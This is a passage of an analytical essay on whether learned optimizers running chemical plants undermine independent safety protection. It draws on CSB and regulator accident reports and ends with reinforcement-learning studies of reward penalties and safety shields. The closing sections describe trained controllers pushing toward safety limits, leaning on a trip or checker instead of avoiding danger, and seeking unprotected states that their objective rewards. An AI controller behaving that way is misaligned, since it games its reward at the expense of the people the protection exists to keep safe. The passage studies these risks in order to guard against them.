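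In the first step of the recipe, molten sodium reacted with another ingredient and gave off heat. At about 182 °C, the operator would start cooling the reactor by injecting water into a jacket around it, where the water boiled away. On the day of the accident, the operator had a colleague call the owners at 1:23 p.m. to report a cooling problem, and the reactor burst ten minutes later. The cooling system had no built-in backup, so a single stuck valve or blocked pipe could have disabled it.

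The reactor's last protection was a rupture disk, a metal plate that bursts at a set pressure and opens a vent. Employees told investigators that one of the owners, a chemical engineer, had sized it for the hydrogen that the reaction produces in normal operation. CSB found no evidence that the company had considered a runaway reaction.

In CSB's laboratory tests, the intended reaction accelerated rapidly at about 177 °C. Above about 199 °C, the sodium also reacted with the solvent, far more violently, and the pressure rose by about 2,200 bar a minute. The disk was set to open at about 28 bar. CSB concluded that once the second reaction had begun, a relief device with that setting was unlikely to prevent the reactor from rupturing, whatever the device's size. The same disk set at about 5 bar probably would have prevented the rupture, because it would have opened during the first reaction and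 let the liquid boil off, removing both heat and reactants.

The company's experience gave little sign of the second reaction. The other owner, a chemist, had developed the recipe in about 110 test batches in a one-liter reactor. He reported that they never went above 193 °C, about six degrees below the temperature at which the solvent reacts. In 2005 the company increased the batch size by a third, with no recorded analysis, and made 133 larger batches before the one that exploded. A run of 133 batches without an explosion is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a 2% chance of an explosion in every batch.

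T2 was an extreme case. Three of its first ten batches had overheated unexpectedly, and loss of cooling is one of the most common causes of runaway reactions. Close to 100% of that hazard was probably uncovered. The accident is good evidence that a relief device can be useless against a plant's main hazard, but we can learn little from it about how many gaps remain in a plant that its engineers have studied properly.

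### Texas City, 2005

CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes how relief valves at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, opened and relieved the pressure, but the material they released exploded and killed 15 people.

On 23 March 2005, operators were restarting a 52-meter distillation tower. They pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours without letting any out. The level gauge covered only the bottom of the tower and was faulty. When the liquid had reached 48 meters, the gauge showed 2.4 meters and falling. A separate high-level alarm did not sound, and the tower had no trip to stop the feed when the level was too high.

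Liquid then spilled into a pipe that ran from the top of the tower down to the relief valves, 45 meters below. The weight of the liquid raised the pressure at the valves to more than 4 bar. Three relief valves opened for six minutes and sent about 196,000 liters to a drum with a stack open to the air. The drum overfilled, and liquid shot out of the top of the stack, fell to the ground and formed a cloud of vapor. The engine of an idling pickup truck probably ignited it. The explosions and fires injured 180 people and killed 15, all of them in or around temporary office trailers. The nearest trailer was 37 meters from the drum.

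The relief valves protected the tower from excessive pressure, as intended, but the drum meant to take their discharge was too small for this much liquid. The drum served 58 relief valves, and BP could not find any record of how engineers had originally sized it. At the time, API's guide to relief systems listed 16 causes of excessive pressure, but not overfilling a vessel.

The reactor's accident calculation could contain the same mistake, because it counts a demand as safely handled whenever the relief valve opens. The valve opens about once in 1,000 years. Suppose its vent pipe ends beside a workplace, and one opening in ten starts a fatal fire. The reactor would then have 0.0001 fatal fires a year, ten times the target, even if the relief valve never failed. Unlike the gap in the table, this risk would shrink if the owner added a second trip, because the relief valve would open less often.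 It would shrink further if the vent led to a flare, which burns the vapor safely.

Another safety device had given the operators a reason to run the tower closer to overfilling. Liquid from the bottom of the tower flowed through a furnace, and a trip protected the furnace by shutting it down if the flow dropped too low. Operators told CSB that at the level in the written procedure, a small drop in level could stop the flow, trip the furnace and end the startup. They therefore kept the level higher than the procedure allowed.

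### Torrance, 2015

The catalytic cracker at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, used hot powdered catalyst to turn heavy oil into gasoline. The catalyst circulated between a reactor full of hydrocarbon vapor and a regenerator, where air burned carbon deposits off it. If the hydrocarbons mixed with the air, they could explode. Gas from the regenerator left through an electrostatic precipitator, which collected dust on charged plates and sparked in normal use.

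CSB's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017) describes an accident that followed an automatic shutdown. On 16 February 2015, a turbine driven by the regenerator's gas vibrated past its limit, and the control system put the unit into a standby state that the company called Safe Park. Safe Park stops the oil feed and closes the valves between the reactor and the regenerator, but hydrocarbons remain in the distillation column next to the reactor, and the precipitator stays on.

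Two safeguards were supposed to keep those hydrocarbons away from the air. Catalyst would pile up on the closed valve below the reactor and form a plug, and steam would keep the reactor at a higher pressure than the column.

The plug failed first, because the valve had eroded over six years of use and the catalyst drained through it within minutes. Two days later, steam was escaping from an opening where workers were trying to isolate the turbine for repair. Operators reduced the main steam supply to the reactor from about 9 tonnes an hour to 3.4 so the workers could get close.

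They were relying on a procedure from a similar repair in 2012, which allowed as little as 0.9 tonnes an hour, a figure the company had never justified with a calculation. The unit had run safely that year on slightly less than 3.4 tonnes, but the plug had held, and the pressure in the column had been only about half as high as in 2015, when a leaking heat exchanger raised it. Hydrocarbons flowed back from the column, through the reactor and the eroded valve, and exploded in the precipitator at 8:48 a.m. on 18 February.

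Nobody died, but four contract workers sought first aid for injuries suffered while fleeing. A large piece of debris landed on scaffolding within a few feet of tanks of highly toxic hydrofluoric acid.

The refinery had installed carbon monoxide analyzers to detect flammable gas on its way to the precipitator. They might have worked in normal operation, when the regenerator is hot enough to partly burn any hydrocarbons that leak into it, which produces carbon monoxide. In standby the regenerator was too cool for that, so the hydrocarbons reached the precipitator without producing carbon monoxide for the analyzers to detect.

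### Hazards created by protective action

The shutdown at Torrance protected the turbine but put the rest of the unit into a standby state whose safe limits nobody had worked out. The company kept the unit in standby partly because restarting from there is faster than from a full shutdown, and partly because it believed a full shutdown might be more dangerous.

The reactor's trip leaves it in a standby state too. It stops the feed and sends coolant at 10 °C through the jacket, but the vessel still contains unreacted material. Suppose the reactor has cooled to 20 °C when the coolant supply fails. Suppose also that without any cooling, the reaction would heat the vessel by 2 degrees a minute at 80 °C. The reaction slows by half with every ten degrees, so at 20 °C the vessel heats 64 times more slowly. If we ignore the reactant that the reaction uses up, the time until the temperature runs away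 from a starting temperature T is

t ≈ 7.2 × 2^((80 − T)/10) minutes

This gives about seven minutes from 80 °C and nearly eight hours from 20 °C. The trip has therefore made the reactor much safer, because operators have most of a shift to restore the cooling. If they don't, only the relief valve is left, because the trip has already closed the feed valve and opened the coolant valve.

If one shutdown in 100 ended in a burst vessel, the reactor would have an extra 0.00001 bursts a year, which equals its whole target. Unnecessary shutdowns would add to this, because they leave the reactor in the same state. An owner can reduce the risk with a second coolant supply or a tank that operators can empty the vessel into, but the accident calculation has to include what happens after the trip.

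### Slow damage inside the limits

Some accidents happen because equipment weakens while every measurement stays within its limits. In 2010 a heat exchanger almost forty years old ruptured at the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington, and the explosion and fire killed seven workers. CSB (2016) attributes the rupture to high temperature hydrogen attack, in which hot hydrogen slowly cracks steel from within. CSB's *Preventive Maintenance* adds that the inspection strategy relied on design conditions rather than actual ones. The industry's curves for predicting this damage also omitted several steel failures that had occurred under conditions the curves classed as safe. A trip cannot stop such damage, and a weakened vessel may burst before the pressure reaches the relief valve's setting. An optimizer that ran a reactor a few degrees hotter than the reactor's designers expected could speed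 up corrosion for years without setting off an alarm. Inspection protects against this, but inspectors need to know the temperatures at which the optimizer has actually been running the vessel.

### What hazard studies can fix

Defenders of the irrelevance claim can reasonably reply that plants carry out hazard studies precisely to find such gaps, and that when a study misses one, the fault lies in the safety design, whoever or whatever controls the plant. People and conventional controls were running all four plants, so it would be odd to treat the accidents as an argument against learned optimizers.

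The record supports part of this reply. One of T2's consultants had recommended a HAZOP, and CSB thinks a thorough one would probably have led the company to test the reaction. CSB found no evidence that the company ever performed one. At Texas City, following an earlier safety review, BP was due to check the unit's relief valves by 31 March 2005, eight days after the explosion.

Engineers have also closed gaps after accidents without needing to understand a controller. API revised its guide in January 2014 to cover overfilling, according to CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*. The new edition requires safer alternatives to open stacks wherever a vapor cloud could explode. At Torrance, the refinery's new owner wrote a standby procedure and confirmed that the steam and the catalyst plug would form adequate barriers. It also changed the controls so that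 the precipitator switches off when the main air blower stops, according to CSB.

But the Torrance refinery's hazard studies had not been enough. A 2006 study found that flammable vapor could reach the precipitator and recommended sensors to detect it, which is why the refinery had the carbon monoxide analyzers. Neither that study nor the ones in 2009 and 2014 covered hydrocarbons reaching the precipitator during standby. Another review correctly predicted that the valve below the reactor would erode, but listed only a financial consequence because it covered only normal operation. The engineers had therefore identified much of what went wrong, but had not connected it to standby, when it was dangerous.

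Other plants' accidents can reveal gaps too, but the lessons may spread slowly. In 1994 a precipitator exploded at a refinery in Westlake, Louisiana, after hydrocarbons reached it by a similar route, and one person died. That year, a distillation tower also overfilled at Milford Haven in Wales, and HSE later recommended an automatic device to prevent this. API's guide did not cover overfilling until 20 years after the Milford Haven accident.

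The CSB acknowledges that a typical hazard study might well have missed the rise in column pressure at Torrance. It suggests that the refinery could have measured the pressure difference between the reactor and the column directly, and shut the unit down completely if the difference became too small. This would have worked whether the difference shrank because of a leaking heat exchanger, too little steam or a cause nobody had predicted.

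This is probably the best defense of independent protection against the criticism that it has gaps. An engineer still has to identify the condition that makes an accident possible, and at Torrance that condition was different in standby than in normal operation.

The reply is therefore right about who is to blame for a gap and often right about how to fix it. But the middle reading holds only if the protection covers every state the optimizer can put the plant in. A hazard study starts from a description of how the plant will run, and its conclusions may not hold if the optimizer runs the plant differently.

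### Whether the optimizer's operating region matters

Each of the three explosions followed a decision about how to run the plant. T2 made bigger batches, the operators at Texas City kept a high liquid level, and ExxonMobil stayed in standby with less steam. The protection already had gaps, but in at least two cases the decisions helped determine whether the plant entered conditions that the protection did not cover. T2 may be the exception, because CSB did not test whether the original batch size would have been safe.

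An optimizer could make a similar change to the reactor without moving the temperature at all. Suppose it raises the feed rate until the vessel holds a third more unreacted material, while the ordinary controllers keep the reactor at 80 °C by using more cooling. Heat production is now

heat production = 1.33 × 2^((T − 80)/10)

Emergency cooling can stop a runaway in this reactor only below about 85 °C, down from 90 °C. The trip acts at about 88 °C, when the reaction produces heat at a rate of about 2.3 and the emergency coolant removes only 1.95, so the runaway continues. That leaves only the relief valve, and the vessel bursts 0.001 times a year, a hundred times the target limit, even though demands are no more frequent than before.

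Even a little time outside the range of conditions examined in the hazard study can affect safety. Suppose that only one deviation in 100,000 is uncovered within that range, but one in 100 gets past both layers outside it. Suppose also that dangerous deviations are equally likely inside and outside the range.

| Share of time outside the studied range | Burst vessels a year | Compared with the target |
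| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.000011 | About equal |
| 1% | 0.000021 | 2 times |
| 10% | 0.00011 | 11 times |
| All | 0.001 | 100 times |

With these invented shares, an optimizer that left the studied range for less than four days a year would double the accident rate, so its average behavior can be misleading.

An optimizer can also reduce these hazards. It may keep the reactor inside the studied range more consistently than operators do, especially if the operators vary the feed from shift to shift. It may also prevent upsets that lead to a shutdown. Texas City exploded during a startup and Torrance during standby, and an optimizer designed for steady production would probably have been switched off in both. But an optimizer that halved the number of shutdowns would also halve the number of times the plant passed through those states. For a plant whose protection is weakest in startup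 and standby, this could improve safety more than a better trip could.

We cannot tell from these accidents which effect is more common with a learned optimizer. They do show that the choice of operating region can matter for any controller with the authority to make it. Whether training makes a controller more likely to find the gaps is a separate question.

Fixed limits on the setpoints can prevent much of the harm, but they have to cover the right quantities. Temperature limits of 75 °C and 82 °C would keep the optimizer from running the reactor at 60 °C, where unreacted material builds up unnoticed. They would not prevent the higher feed rate, because the temperature in that example never changes. Separate limits on temperature and feed would still allow the lowest permitted temperature together with the highest permitted feed, so the hazard study has to examine that combination too.

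A limit on the amount of unreacted material would be better because it would cover both examples. Engineers can estimate this amount by comparing the reactant added with the heat removed by the coolant. A trip that stopped the feed when the estimate was too high would act before a runaway began. The remaining gaps would involve other quantities that nobody has thought to measure.

An owner who defends the weak reading can list the operating range covered by the hazard study among the safety system's assumptions and check whether the optimizer stays inside it. A few weeks of records would show whether the optimizer runs the reactor at combinations of temperature and feed that the study never examined. If it does, the owner could extend the study or restrict the optimizer without waiting for a trip.

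## Whether people keep the protection in working order

Even if the optimizer stays inside the range that the hazard study covered, the trip protects the reactor only while people maintain it. The calculations assume that technicians test it every year, repair any faults they find and leave it switched on. The optimizer is assumed to have no access to the trip, but technicians can bypass it, engineers can change its setting and managers can postpone its tests, and all of them work in a plant that the optimizer runs. If the optimizer makes any of these actions more convenient, it can weaken the trip without sending it a signal.

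### Drift toward the limits of safe operation

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, gives an influential account of how protection decays. He pictures people working inside a space with three boundaries, beyond which the company fails financially, the workload becomes unacceptable, or the work is no longer safe. Managers push for efficiency, which moves work away from the first boundary, and staff look for ways of working that take less effort, which moves it away from the second. Small daily variations in how people do a job give them many chances to find cheaper and easier methods. Both pressures push practice toward the safety boundary, so it drifts that way unless something counters them.

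Several layers of protection make the drift harder to notice. If a technician bypasses the reactor's trip for a week, the chance that it will be needed in that time is about one in 500, so probably nothing will happen. Whether the bypass was reasonable also depends on the condition of the relief valve, which someone else may look after. Rasmussen concludes that layered defenses are likely to degrade over time wherever cost pressure dominates.

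Rasmussen's evidence comes largely from accident investigations and court reports, including those on Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, so it leaves out organizations that noticed the drift and corrected it. Like Sagan, he expects people to use up any extra safety margin, and he thinks safety campaigns work only while they continue. He would rather make the boundaries of safe operation visible, so that people know how close they are to them.

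### How an optimizer could speed up the drift

Frequent trips give people a reason to weaken the protection. In the worst row of the earlier margin example, the optimizer runs the reactor at an average of 83.2 °C and causes 3.3 demands a year. Suppose an engineer raises the trip setting from 88 °C to 89.6 °C to reduce lost production. Demands fall back to 0.1 a year, as the design assumed, so anyone who counted only demands would think the problem was solved. But the temperature can climb another 2 degrees before the emergency coolant arrives, and the coolant can save the reactor only below 90 °C. It now arrives at 91.6 °C, so every demand depends on the relief valve. The vessel bursts 0.001 times a year, which is a hundred times the target and about seven times the rate before the change.

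After years of smooth operation, testing the trip can seem like a waste of time, because a trip that has not acted seems to be in good order. With no tests for ten years, its average failure probability would be about 0.09. If the optimizer had cut demands to 0.001 a year, as in the best row of the same example, the reactor would still comfortably meet its target. But if half the original demands came from sudden equipment failures that the optimizer could not prevent, at least 0.05 demands a year would remain, and the vessel would burst nearly five times as often as the target allows. Smooth operation therefore makes up for some neglected testing, but possibly much less than it appears to.

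**Lack of practice** weakens operators' manual skill, as *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) points out. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, but after years of watching a computer do it, the same operator may overshoot in both directions like a beginner. The computer hands over control mainly when something has gone wrong, which is when the job needs more skill than usual.

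Operators who only watch also know less about the current state of the plant. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. There is no time for this in an emergency. She also cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. If the reactor's cooling jacket slowly fouled, for example, the controller would keep opening the coolant valve, and the temperature would look normal until the valve was fully open.

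The reactor avoids part of this problem because the trip shuts it down automatically, which Bainbridge recommends where shutdown is simple and cheap. The operators' skill does not change the trip's failure probability of 0.01, but it matters for their remaining jobs, such as restoring cooling after a shutdown, recognizing a failed trip, and watching the reactor while the trip is in bypass. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields that depend on automation, reports that better technology has not removed the difficulty.

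We should not simply add these effects, because an optimizer that causes frequent trips gives operators practice, and one that runs smoothly gives them little reason to bypass the protection.

### Buncefield, 2005

Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, could hold 6 million liters of petrol. A gauge showed control room staff the petrol level and operated three alarms. If the petrol rose above the alarm levels, an independent switch was supposed to close the valves on the incoming pipelines automatically, so it was a trip in the sense used here. *Buncefield*, a 2011 report by the COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulators for major hazards, explains why neither the gauge nor the switch worked.

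At 3:05 a.m. on 11 December 2005, the gauge stuck while petrol was still flowing in. All three alarms depended on the gauge, so none sounded. The switch did not act either. Petrol began spilling from the roof by 5:37 a.m., and the vapor exploded just after 6 a.m. The accident injured more than 40 people, and the fire lasted five days.

Contractors had fitted the switch on 1 July 2004. Technicians could test it without filling the tank by raising a lever, which imitated a full tank. The lever was meant to be horizontal during normal operation. Its lower position was useful only where the same model was used to detect a low level, and on Tank 912 it disabled the switch. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, but the manufacturer had not explained this to the installer. The installer's staff seem to have thought the padlock was for preventing tampering, so they did not fit it.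 After periodic tests, technicians left the lever either in the disabled position or free to fall into it.

The proof test therefore created a hidden fault instead of revealing one. The switch was vulnerable for just over 17 months. According to the Joint Research Centre, the depot's original switches from the early 1980s could not be checked, so a switch with a test lever must have looked like an improvement.

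The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle again, and sometimes called the contractor. Each repair was quick, so it probably seemed reasonable to carry on. But nobody entered these failures in the defects log, and the operations manager did not know how often they happened.

The depot had also kept tanks in use when people knew their switches were missing or broken. In 2004, Tank 912 stayed in use for about three months after staff learned that its previous switch did not work. Tank 911 operated without a switch for at least nine months. The gauges were unreliable and the switches were often out of service, so staff relied more on each to compensate for the other.

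This fits Rasmussen's account fairly well. The depot's throughput had grown fourfold since the late 1960s, and supervisors sometimes worked 84 hours in seven days. The missing padlock fits less well, because the installer left it off through a misunderstanding and saved almost no money or effort by doing so. The judge who sentenced the five companies involved said that cost cutting as such was not a major feature of the prosecution's case, and blamed slackness, inefficiency and complacency.

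### Institute, West Virginia, 2008

At Bayer CropScience's plant in Institute, people deliberately bypassed the protection. CSB's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) describes the residue treater, a 17,000-liter vessel that heated waste solvent to destroy the leftover insecticide in it. The insecticide, methomyl, gives off heat as it breaks down. Operators were supposed to partly fill the vessel with clean solvent and heat it to about 135 °C before adding any waste, so that the methomyl would break down as it entered. In a cold vessel, the methomyl would accumulate, as unreacted material does in the cold reactor example.

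One interlock kept the feed valve closed until the vessel was hot enough, and another until the liquid was circulating. But the heater could reach only about 130 °C, so some operators bypassed the temperature interlock when the solvent was within 5 to 10 degrees of the operating temperature and let the first methomyl provide the remaining heat. This got around an equipment problem that nobody had fixed. Supervisors commonly left the system logged in with their passwords so that operators could bypass troublesome safety systems during startup.

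In August 2008, the staff were restarting the unit with a new vessel and an unfamiliar control system. They found one valve missing and another broken. The methomyl had stayed dissolved, so the equipment that normally collected its crystals was empty, and the staff concluded that the unit was not producing methomyl. The methomyl concentration in the waste reached as much as 40%, nearly twice the usual level. Nobody reviewed the laboratory results that would have revealed the mistake.

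At about 4 a.m. on 28 August, an operator opened the feed valve by hand and began filling a nearly empty, unheated vessel. Operators had bypassed the temperature interlock, and programmers had left the circulation interlock bypassed. That evening the temperature began to rise. The operator on duty thought the heater was working, but its steam valve was closed and the heat was coming from the methomyl. The vessel exploded at 10:33 p.m., fatally injuring two workers whom the control room had sent to check the rising pressure. The vessel's relief system was designed for a methomyl concentration of about 1%, but the actual concentration was at least 40%.

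The dangerous bypass lasted about 18 and a half hours, but the habit of bypassing interlocks was older. After a fatal explosion in the same unit in 1993, investigators had recommended a review of the procedures for bypassing interlocks, including temporary bypasses during startup. A 2005 hazard study still assumed that the temperature interlock would work and concluded that the vessel needed no further protection. CSB later recommended that Bayer's hazard studies specifically examine the risk of people deliberately bypassing safeguards (*Status Change Summary*, 2017).

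These interlocks were part of the plant's ordinary control system, whereas the reactor's safety system is assumed to be independent. This difference only partly weakens the comparison, because technicians also need a way to bypass an independent trip for testing and repairs, and a supervisor can leave a password logged in even when the hardware is separate.

### What a bypass costs

A trip cannot act while it is in bypass. If the reactor's trip spends 5% of the year in bypass, or about 18 days, its probability of failure on demand is

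0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595

This is about 0.06, six times the design figure. The vessel then bursts six times as often as the target allows, even if the optimizer causes no extra demands.

| Time in bypass | Trip, probability of failure on demand | Burst vessels a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| 72 hours once a year | 0.018 | 0.000018 |
| 12 hours every month | 0.026 | 0.000026 |
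| 5% of the year | 0.06 | 0.00006 |
| 5% of the year, with 20% of demands in that time | 0.21 | 0.0002 |

The last row matters because people often bypass trips during startup, when upsets may be more common. At Institute, the operators bypassed the interlock during the stage it was meant to protect.

Bypasses also remove the ceiling on the accident rate. At ten demands a year, a trip that is bypassed 5% of the time would miss one demand every two years for that reason alone, each time leaving the relief valve to protect the vessel. The vessel would burst about 0.005 times a year, roughly 25 times the ceiling for a trip that is always in service.

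An operator can stand in for the trip during a bypass. If the operator watches the pressure and stops the feed in time on nine demands out of ten, the overall failure probability falls from 0.06 to about 0.015. If the operator is out of practice and succeeds only half the time, it falls to about 0.035. Bainbridge considers it impossible for a person to do this kind of task well, watching a steady pressure reading for 12 hours, so the operator would need an alarm.

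### What inspectors have found

Inspectors find poorly controlled bypasses and much late maintenance, but their public figures do not include the share of time that trips are bypassed.

American rules let offshore oil and gas operators bypass safety devices temporarily for startup, maintenance or testing. BSEE (2025), the offshore safety regulator, found that several operators also allowed bypasses for "repair" and "troubleshooting", and that their procedures did not define "maintenance" well. At one operator, some 12-hour bypasses required only a conversation with a control room operator and the installation's manager.

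The British figures mostly concern maintenance on offshore installations.

| Period | Finding |
| --- | --- |
| Inspections ending in 2007 | Plant in poor physical condition at more than half of the sites; backlogs of 26,000 hours of non-routine work |
| 2014 | Average backlog of 8,900 hours of safety-critical work per installation, up from about 2,000 in 2009 |
| December 2022 | 17,800 hours of safety-critical work outstanding on the Magnus platform |
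| 2024 | Inspectors rated 30% of the topics they assessed as poor or unacceptable |

The first row comes from SHP's *Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry* (2009), which also reports good progress by that year. Drilling Contractor's *3-year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity* reports from the same inspections that people across the industry had a poor understanding of how worn equipment outside the safety-critical category could affect the control of a major accident. This finding bears directly on the claim that a learned optimizer's behavior is irrelevant to safety.

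OE Digital's *Tackling the backlog* gives the 2014 figures, which come from the industry's own association. Energy Voice took the Magnus figure from a letter by the regulator and has also reported nearly 26,000 hours of outstanding safety-critical work on another platform, Forties Alpha. Moore (2025) reports the 2024 result in *Nearly One-Third of Offshore Safety Checks Fail to Meet Standards* and notes that the sector had no deaths that year.

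These backlogs are hard to convert into a failure probability for a trip. About 10,000 of the hours at Magnus concerned explosion-protected electrical equipment, and a late job elsewhere might or might not be a proof test. Old offshore platforms may also differ from chemical plants. But the figures show that a substantial amount of safety-critical work is late even in a closely regulated industry, so an owner needs to check that every test happens on time rather than assume it.

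### Rules against drift, and help from automation

Defenders of independent protection can answer that the standards already deal with this. IEC 61511 requires periodic proof tests and a comparison of the actual demand rate with the one the owner assumed. According to Instrumentation Tools, an engineering website, the standard allows a plant to keep running with a safety device in bypass only after a hazard analysis of the compensating measures. Kenexis adds that the owner must limit how long each bypass lasts.

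Chevron's own rules also require staff to consider alternatives before bypassing a critical protection, and to put any bypass longer than 72 hours through the company's management of change process. A time limit on each bypass helps most when people forget to end one. It doesn't limit the total time in bypass, because a plant could bypass its trip for 12 hours every month without any single bypass approaching 72 hours. The owner therefore also needs a yearly allowance for total bypass time, and Kenexis says that the acceptable amount depends on what the original design assumed.

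If people at the reactor followed these rules, the trip would perform close to its design figure, whatever the optimizer did. But Bayer had password protection and Buncefield had periodic tests, so an owner also has to find out whether the rules work in practice. Kenexis says many operating companies don't do some of the work the standard sets for the operating phase, and *The site safety challenge*, from exida, another functional-safety consultancy, questions whether sites track how late their proof tests are.

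Outside pressure can help keep protection in working order. HSE (2025) says its inspections of 13 offshore production operators between 2022 and 2024 led to major safety improvements. This is the regulator's judgment of its own program, but it is some evidence that safety practices can improve over time as well as deteriorate.

Automation could also have prevented some of the mistakes in both accidents. At Buncefield, the gauge system could compare the expected and actual movement of a tank's level and raise an alarm if they differed. The Joint Research Centre reports that this function appears not to have been set up correctly for Tank 912, and that operators were not using it properly. At Institute, a program could have blocked the feed until someone had reviewed the laboratory results. In the reactor, software could count the hours in bypass and warn a manager outside the control room.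 An optimizer that reduced the operators' workload might also weaken one of the pressures Rasmussen describes.

### How far the evidence reaches learned optimizers

The two accidents show that people disable protection, misunderstand it and get used to working without it. Salem's breakers show that people also neglect it. None of these plants had a learned optimizer, so any link between these effects and a learned optimizer is an inference, stronger for some effects than for others.

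The inference about bypasses is the most convincing. Operators at Institute bypassed an interlock because it interfered with production, and operators would presumably feel the same about a trip that an optimizer kept setting off. But they could also switch off the optimizer, which takes less work than replacing a heater. The owner might not let them if the optimizer is making money for the plant.

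Smooth operation may plausibly lead people to skip tests, but this effect has the least evidence. Neither accident supports it, because both plants were struggling with unreliable equipment, and at Buncefield people did test the switch. The British backlogs don't support it either, because they come with no comparison between smooth-running plants and troubled ones.

Experiments support Bainbridge's argument about skill. Control loops have long adjusted valves for operators, so an optimizer that chooses setpoints would mainly take away their practice in judging which temperature and feed rate suit the reactor. Operators would need that judgment to notice that the optimizer's choices had become dangerous. Bainbridge suggests short periods of manual control in each shift, or simulator training where that is impractical. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she thinks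 training for extreme situations must teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

An owner can test these inferences in much less time than the assumed interval between demands, by comparing hours in bypass, overdue proof tests and changes to trip settings before and after an optimizer takes over. If time in bypass rose from 1% to 5%, for example, the first year's log would show about two extra weeks of bypass.

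## Whether a learning controller strains protection differently

Operators and conventional controllers also strain the protection system, so learning matters only if a trained controller does so more often or in ways that the trip and the relief valve handle less well.

Defenders of the irrelevance claim see no difference between a learning controller and other sources of failure, because the trip acts the same way after a bad setpoint as after a stuck coolant valve. They treat the optimizer as one more source of demands on the safety system, and hold that the analyst needs to know only how often it causes them.

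Critics reply that learning changes how often the reactor enters particular states. Random equipment faults put it into good and bad states more or less regardless of profit. A learned optimizer keeps returning to any state its objective rewards, which may include one that engineers left unprotected because they expected it almost never to occur.

In the cold reactor example, the effect is large. At 60 °C with the normal feed, the trip cannot stop a runaway, so the vessel bursts if the relief valve also fails. Suppose a faulty sensor puts the reactor in this state for one day in 100 years. With 0.1 demands a year, that adds about 0.00000003 burst vessels a year, which an engineer could reasonably ignore. If an optimizer trained for purity keeps the reactor there all year, the figure is 0.001, a hundred times the target.

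This argument concerns optimizing more than learning, since an engineer seeking extra purity could make the same change. But an engineer would have to propose it, and colleagues could object, whereas nobody can tell by inspecting a neural network which states it will drive the process toward. Training data also contain few abnormal states. According to the ISO/IEC technical report reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, continued training can overemphasize common data and overlook "extreme, but critical, conditions." A learned optimizer may therefore be least reliable in the states where a demand on the safety system is most likely.

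### What a trip costs in training

*Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (Brandner and Lucia, 2025) reports that engineers in process control usually enter safety limits into training as penalties in the reward. A conventional model-based optimizer can treat a limit as a constraint that its predictions must satisfy. With a penalty, crossing the limit only lowers the reward, so training trades violations off against extra output.

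The earlier margin example shows what this trade-off does. Take the reactor with the steadier temperature, whose standard deviation is 1.6 °C, and suppose that output rises with the reaction rate, by about 7% per degree. If each trip costs c days of output and the reactor trips N times a year, the optimizer maximizes

yearly output = 2^((T − 80)/10) × (365 − cN)

where T is the average temperature and N follows from the distance between T and the trip setting of 88 °C.

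| Cost of a trip in training | Best average temperature | Demands a year | Burst vessels a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 88 °C, at the trip setting | about 300 | 0.0002 |
| 2 days of output | 83.6 °C | 7 | 0.00017 |
| 10 days | 82.7 °C | 1.2 | 0.00008 |
| 100 days | 81.6 °C | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 days | 80.7 °C | 0.009 | 0.0000009 |

No real plant could trip 300 times a year, but a simulator that restarts instantly after each trip has no downtime. An optimizer trained in it can learn to keep raising the temperature and rely on the trip to stop the rise.

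If a trip loses two days of output and the training penalty equals that loss, the vessel bursts 17 times as often as the target allows under the most productive policy. To keep demands at 0.1 a year, the penalty has to be about 100 days of output, far more than the plant loses. Someone therefore has to set the penalty for safety reasons, because a penalty based on profit alone is too low.

Even a high penalty leaves the optimizer running fairly close to the limit, because raising the penalty from 100 days to 1,000 lowers the temperature by less than one degree. If a sticking valve then increased the standard deviation from 1.6 to 2 °C, the optimizer trained with the 100-day penalty would cause 1.8 demands a year instead of 0.1, unless it detected the change and lowered the temperature. The penalty also doesn't address the cold reactor, where demands need not be more frequent.

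### Training behind a checker

Engineers can also keep a learner safe during training with a shield, a checker that blocks or replaces unsafe actions before they take effect. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the simple example of a program learning to cross a grid with lava in it. At every step, the shield removes moves that are too risky. Without the shield, the program earned a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training.

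*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common shield design that leaves the learner alone until it is about to take an unsafe action, then substitutes a proven fallback. This resembles the Simplex architecture and a protection-system trip.

If the checker replaces a dangerous action with a safe one, the learner may never experience the consequences of the dangerous action. Proposing either action leads to the same result and the same reward, so training gives the learner no reason to prefer the safe one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy trained this way "may rely on the filter."

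Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues ran the largest early test of this, reported in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022). They trained 880 agents, with or without a checker, to balance a pendulum or dock a simulated spacecraft, then tested each one with the checker on and off. These are averages for one learning algorithm and one type of checker in two-dimensional docking, where the checker enforced speed limits.

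| Training | Interventions per run, checker on | Docked successfully, checker on | Docked successfully, checker off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No checker, no penalty | 269 | 60% | 47% |
| No checker, penalty for breaking a limit | 1.0 | 67% | 68% |
| Checker, no penalty | 242 | 85% | 83% |
| Checker, penalty for each intervention | 1.1 | 88% | 89% |

The penalty affected how often the checker intervened far more than training with the checker did. Agents trained without a penalty flew too fast, and the checker had to slow them down, whether or not they had trained with it. Success rates alone would not have shown this, because the agents in the third row docked almost as often with the checker off, even though they broke the limits about 155 times per run.

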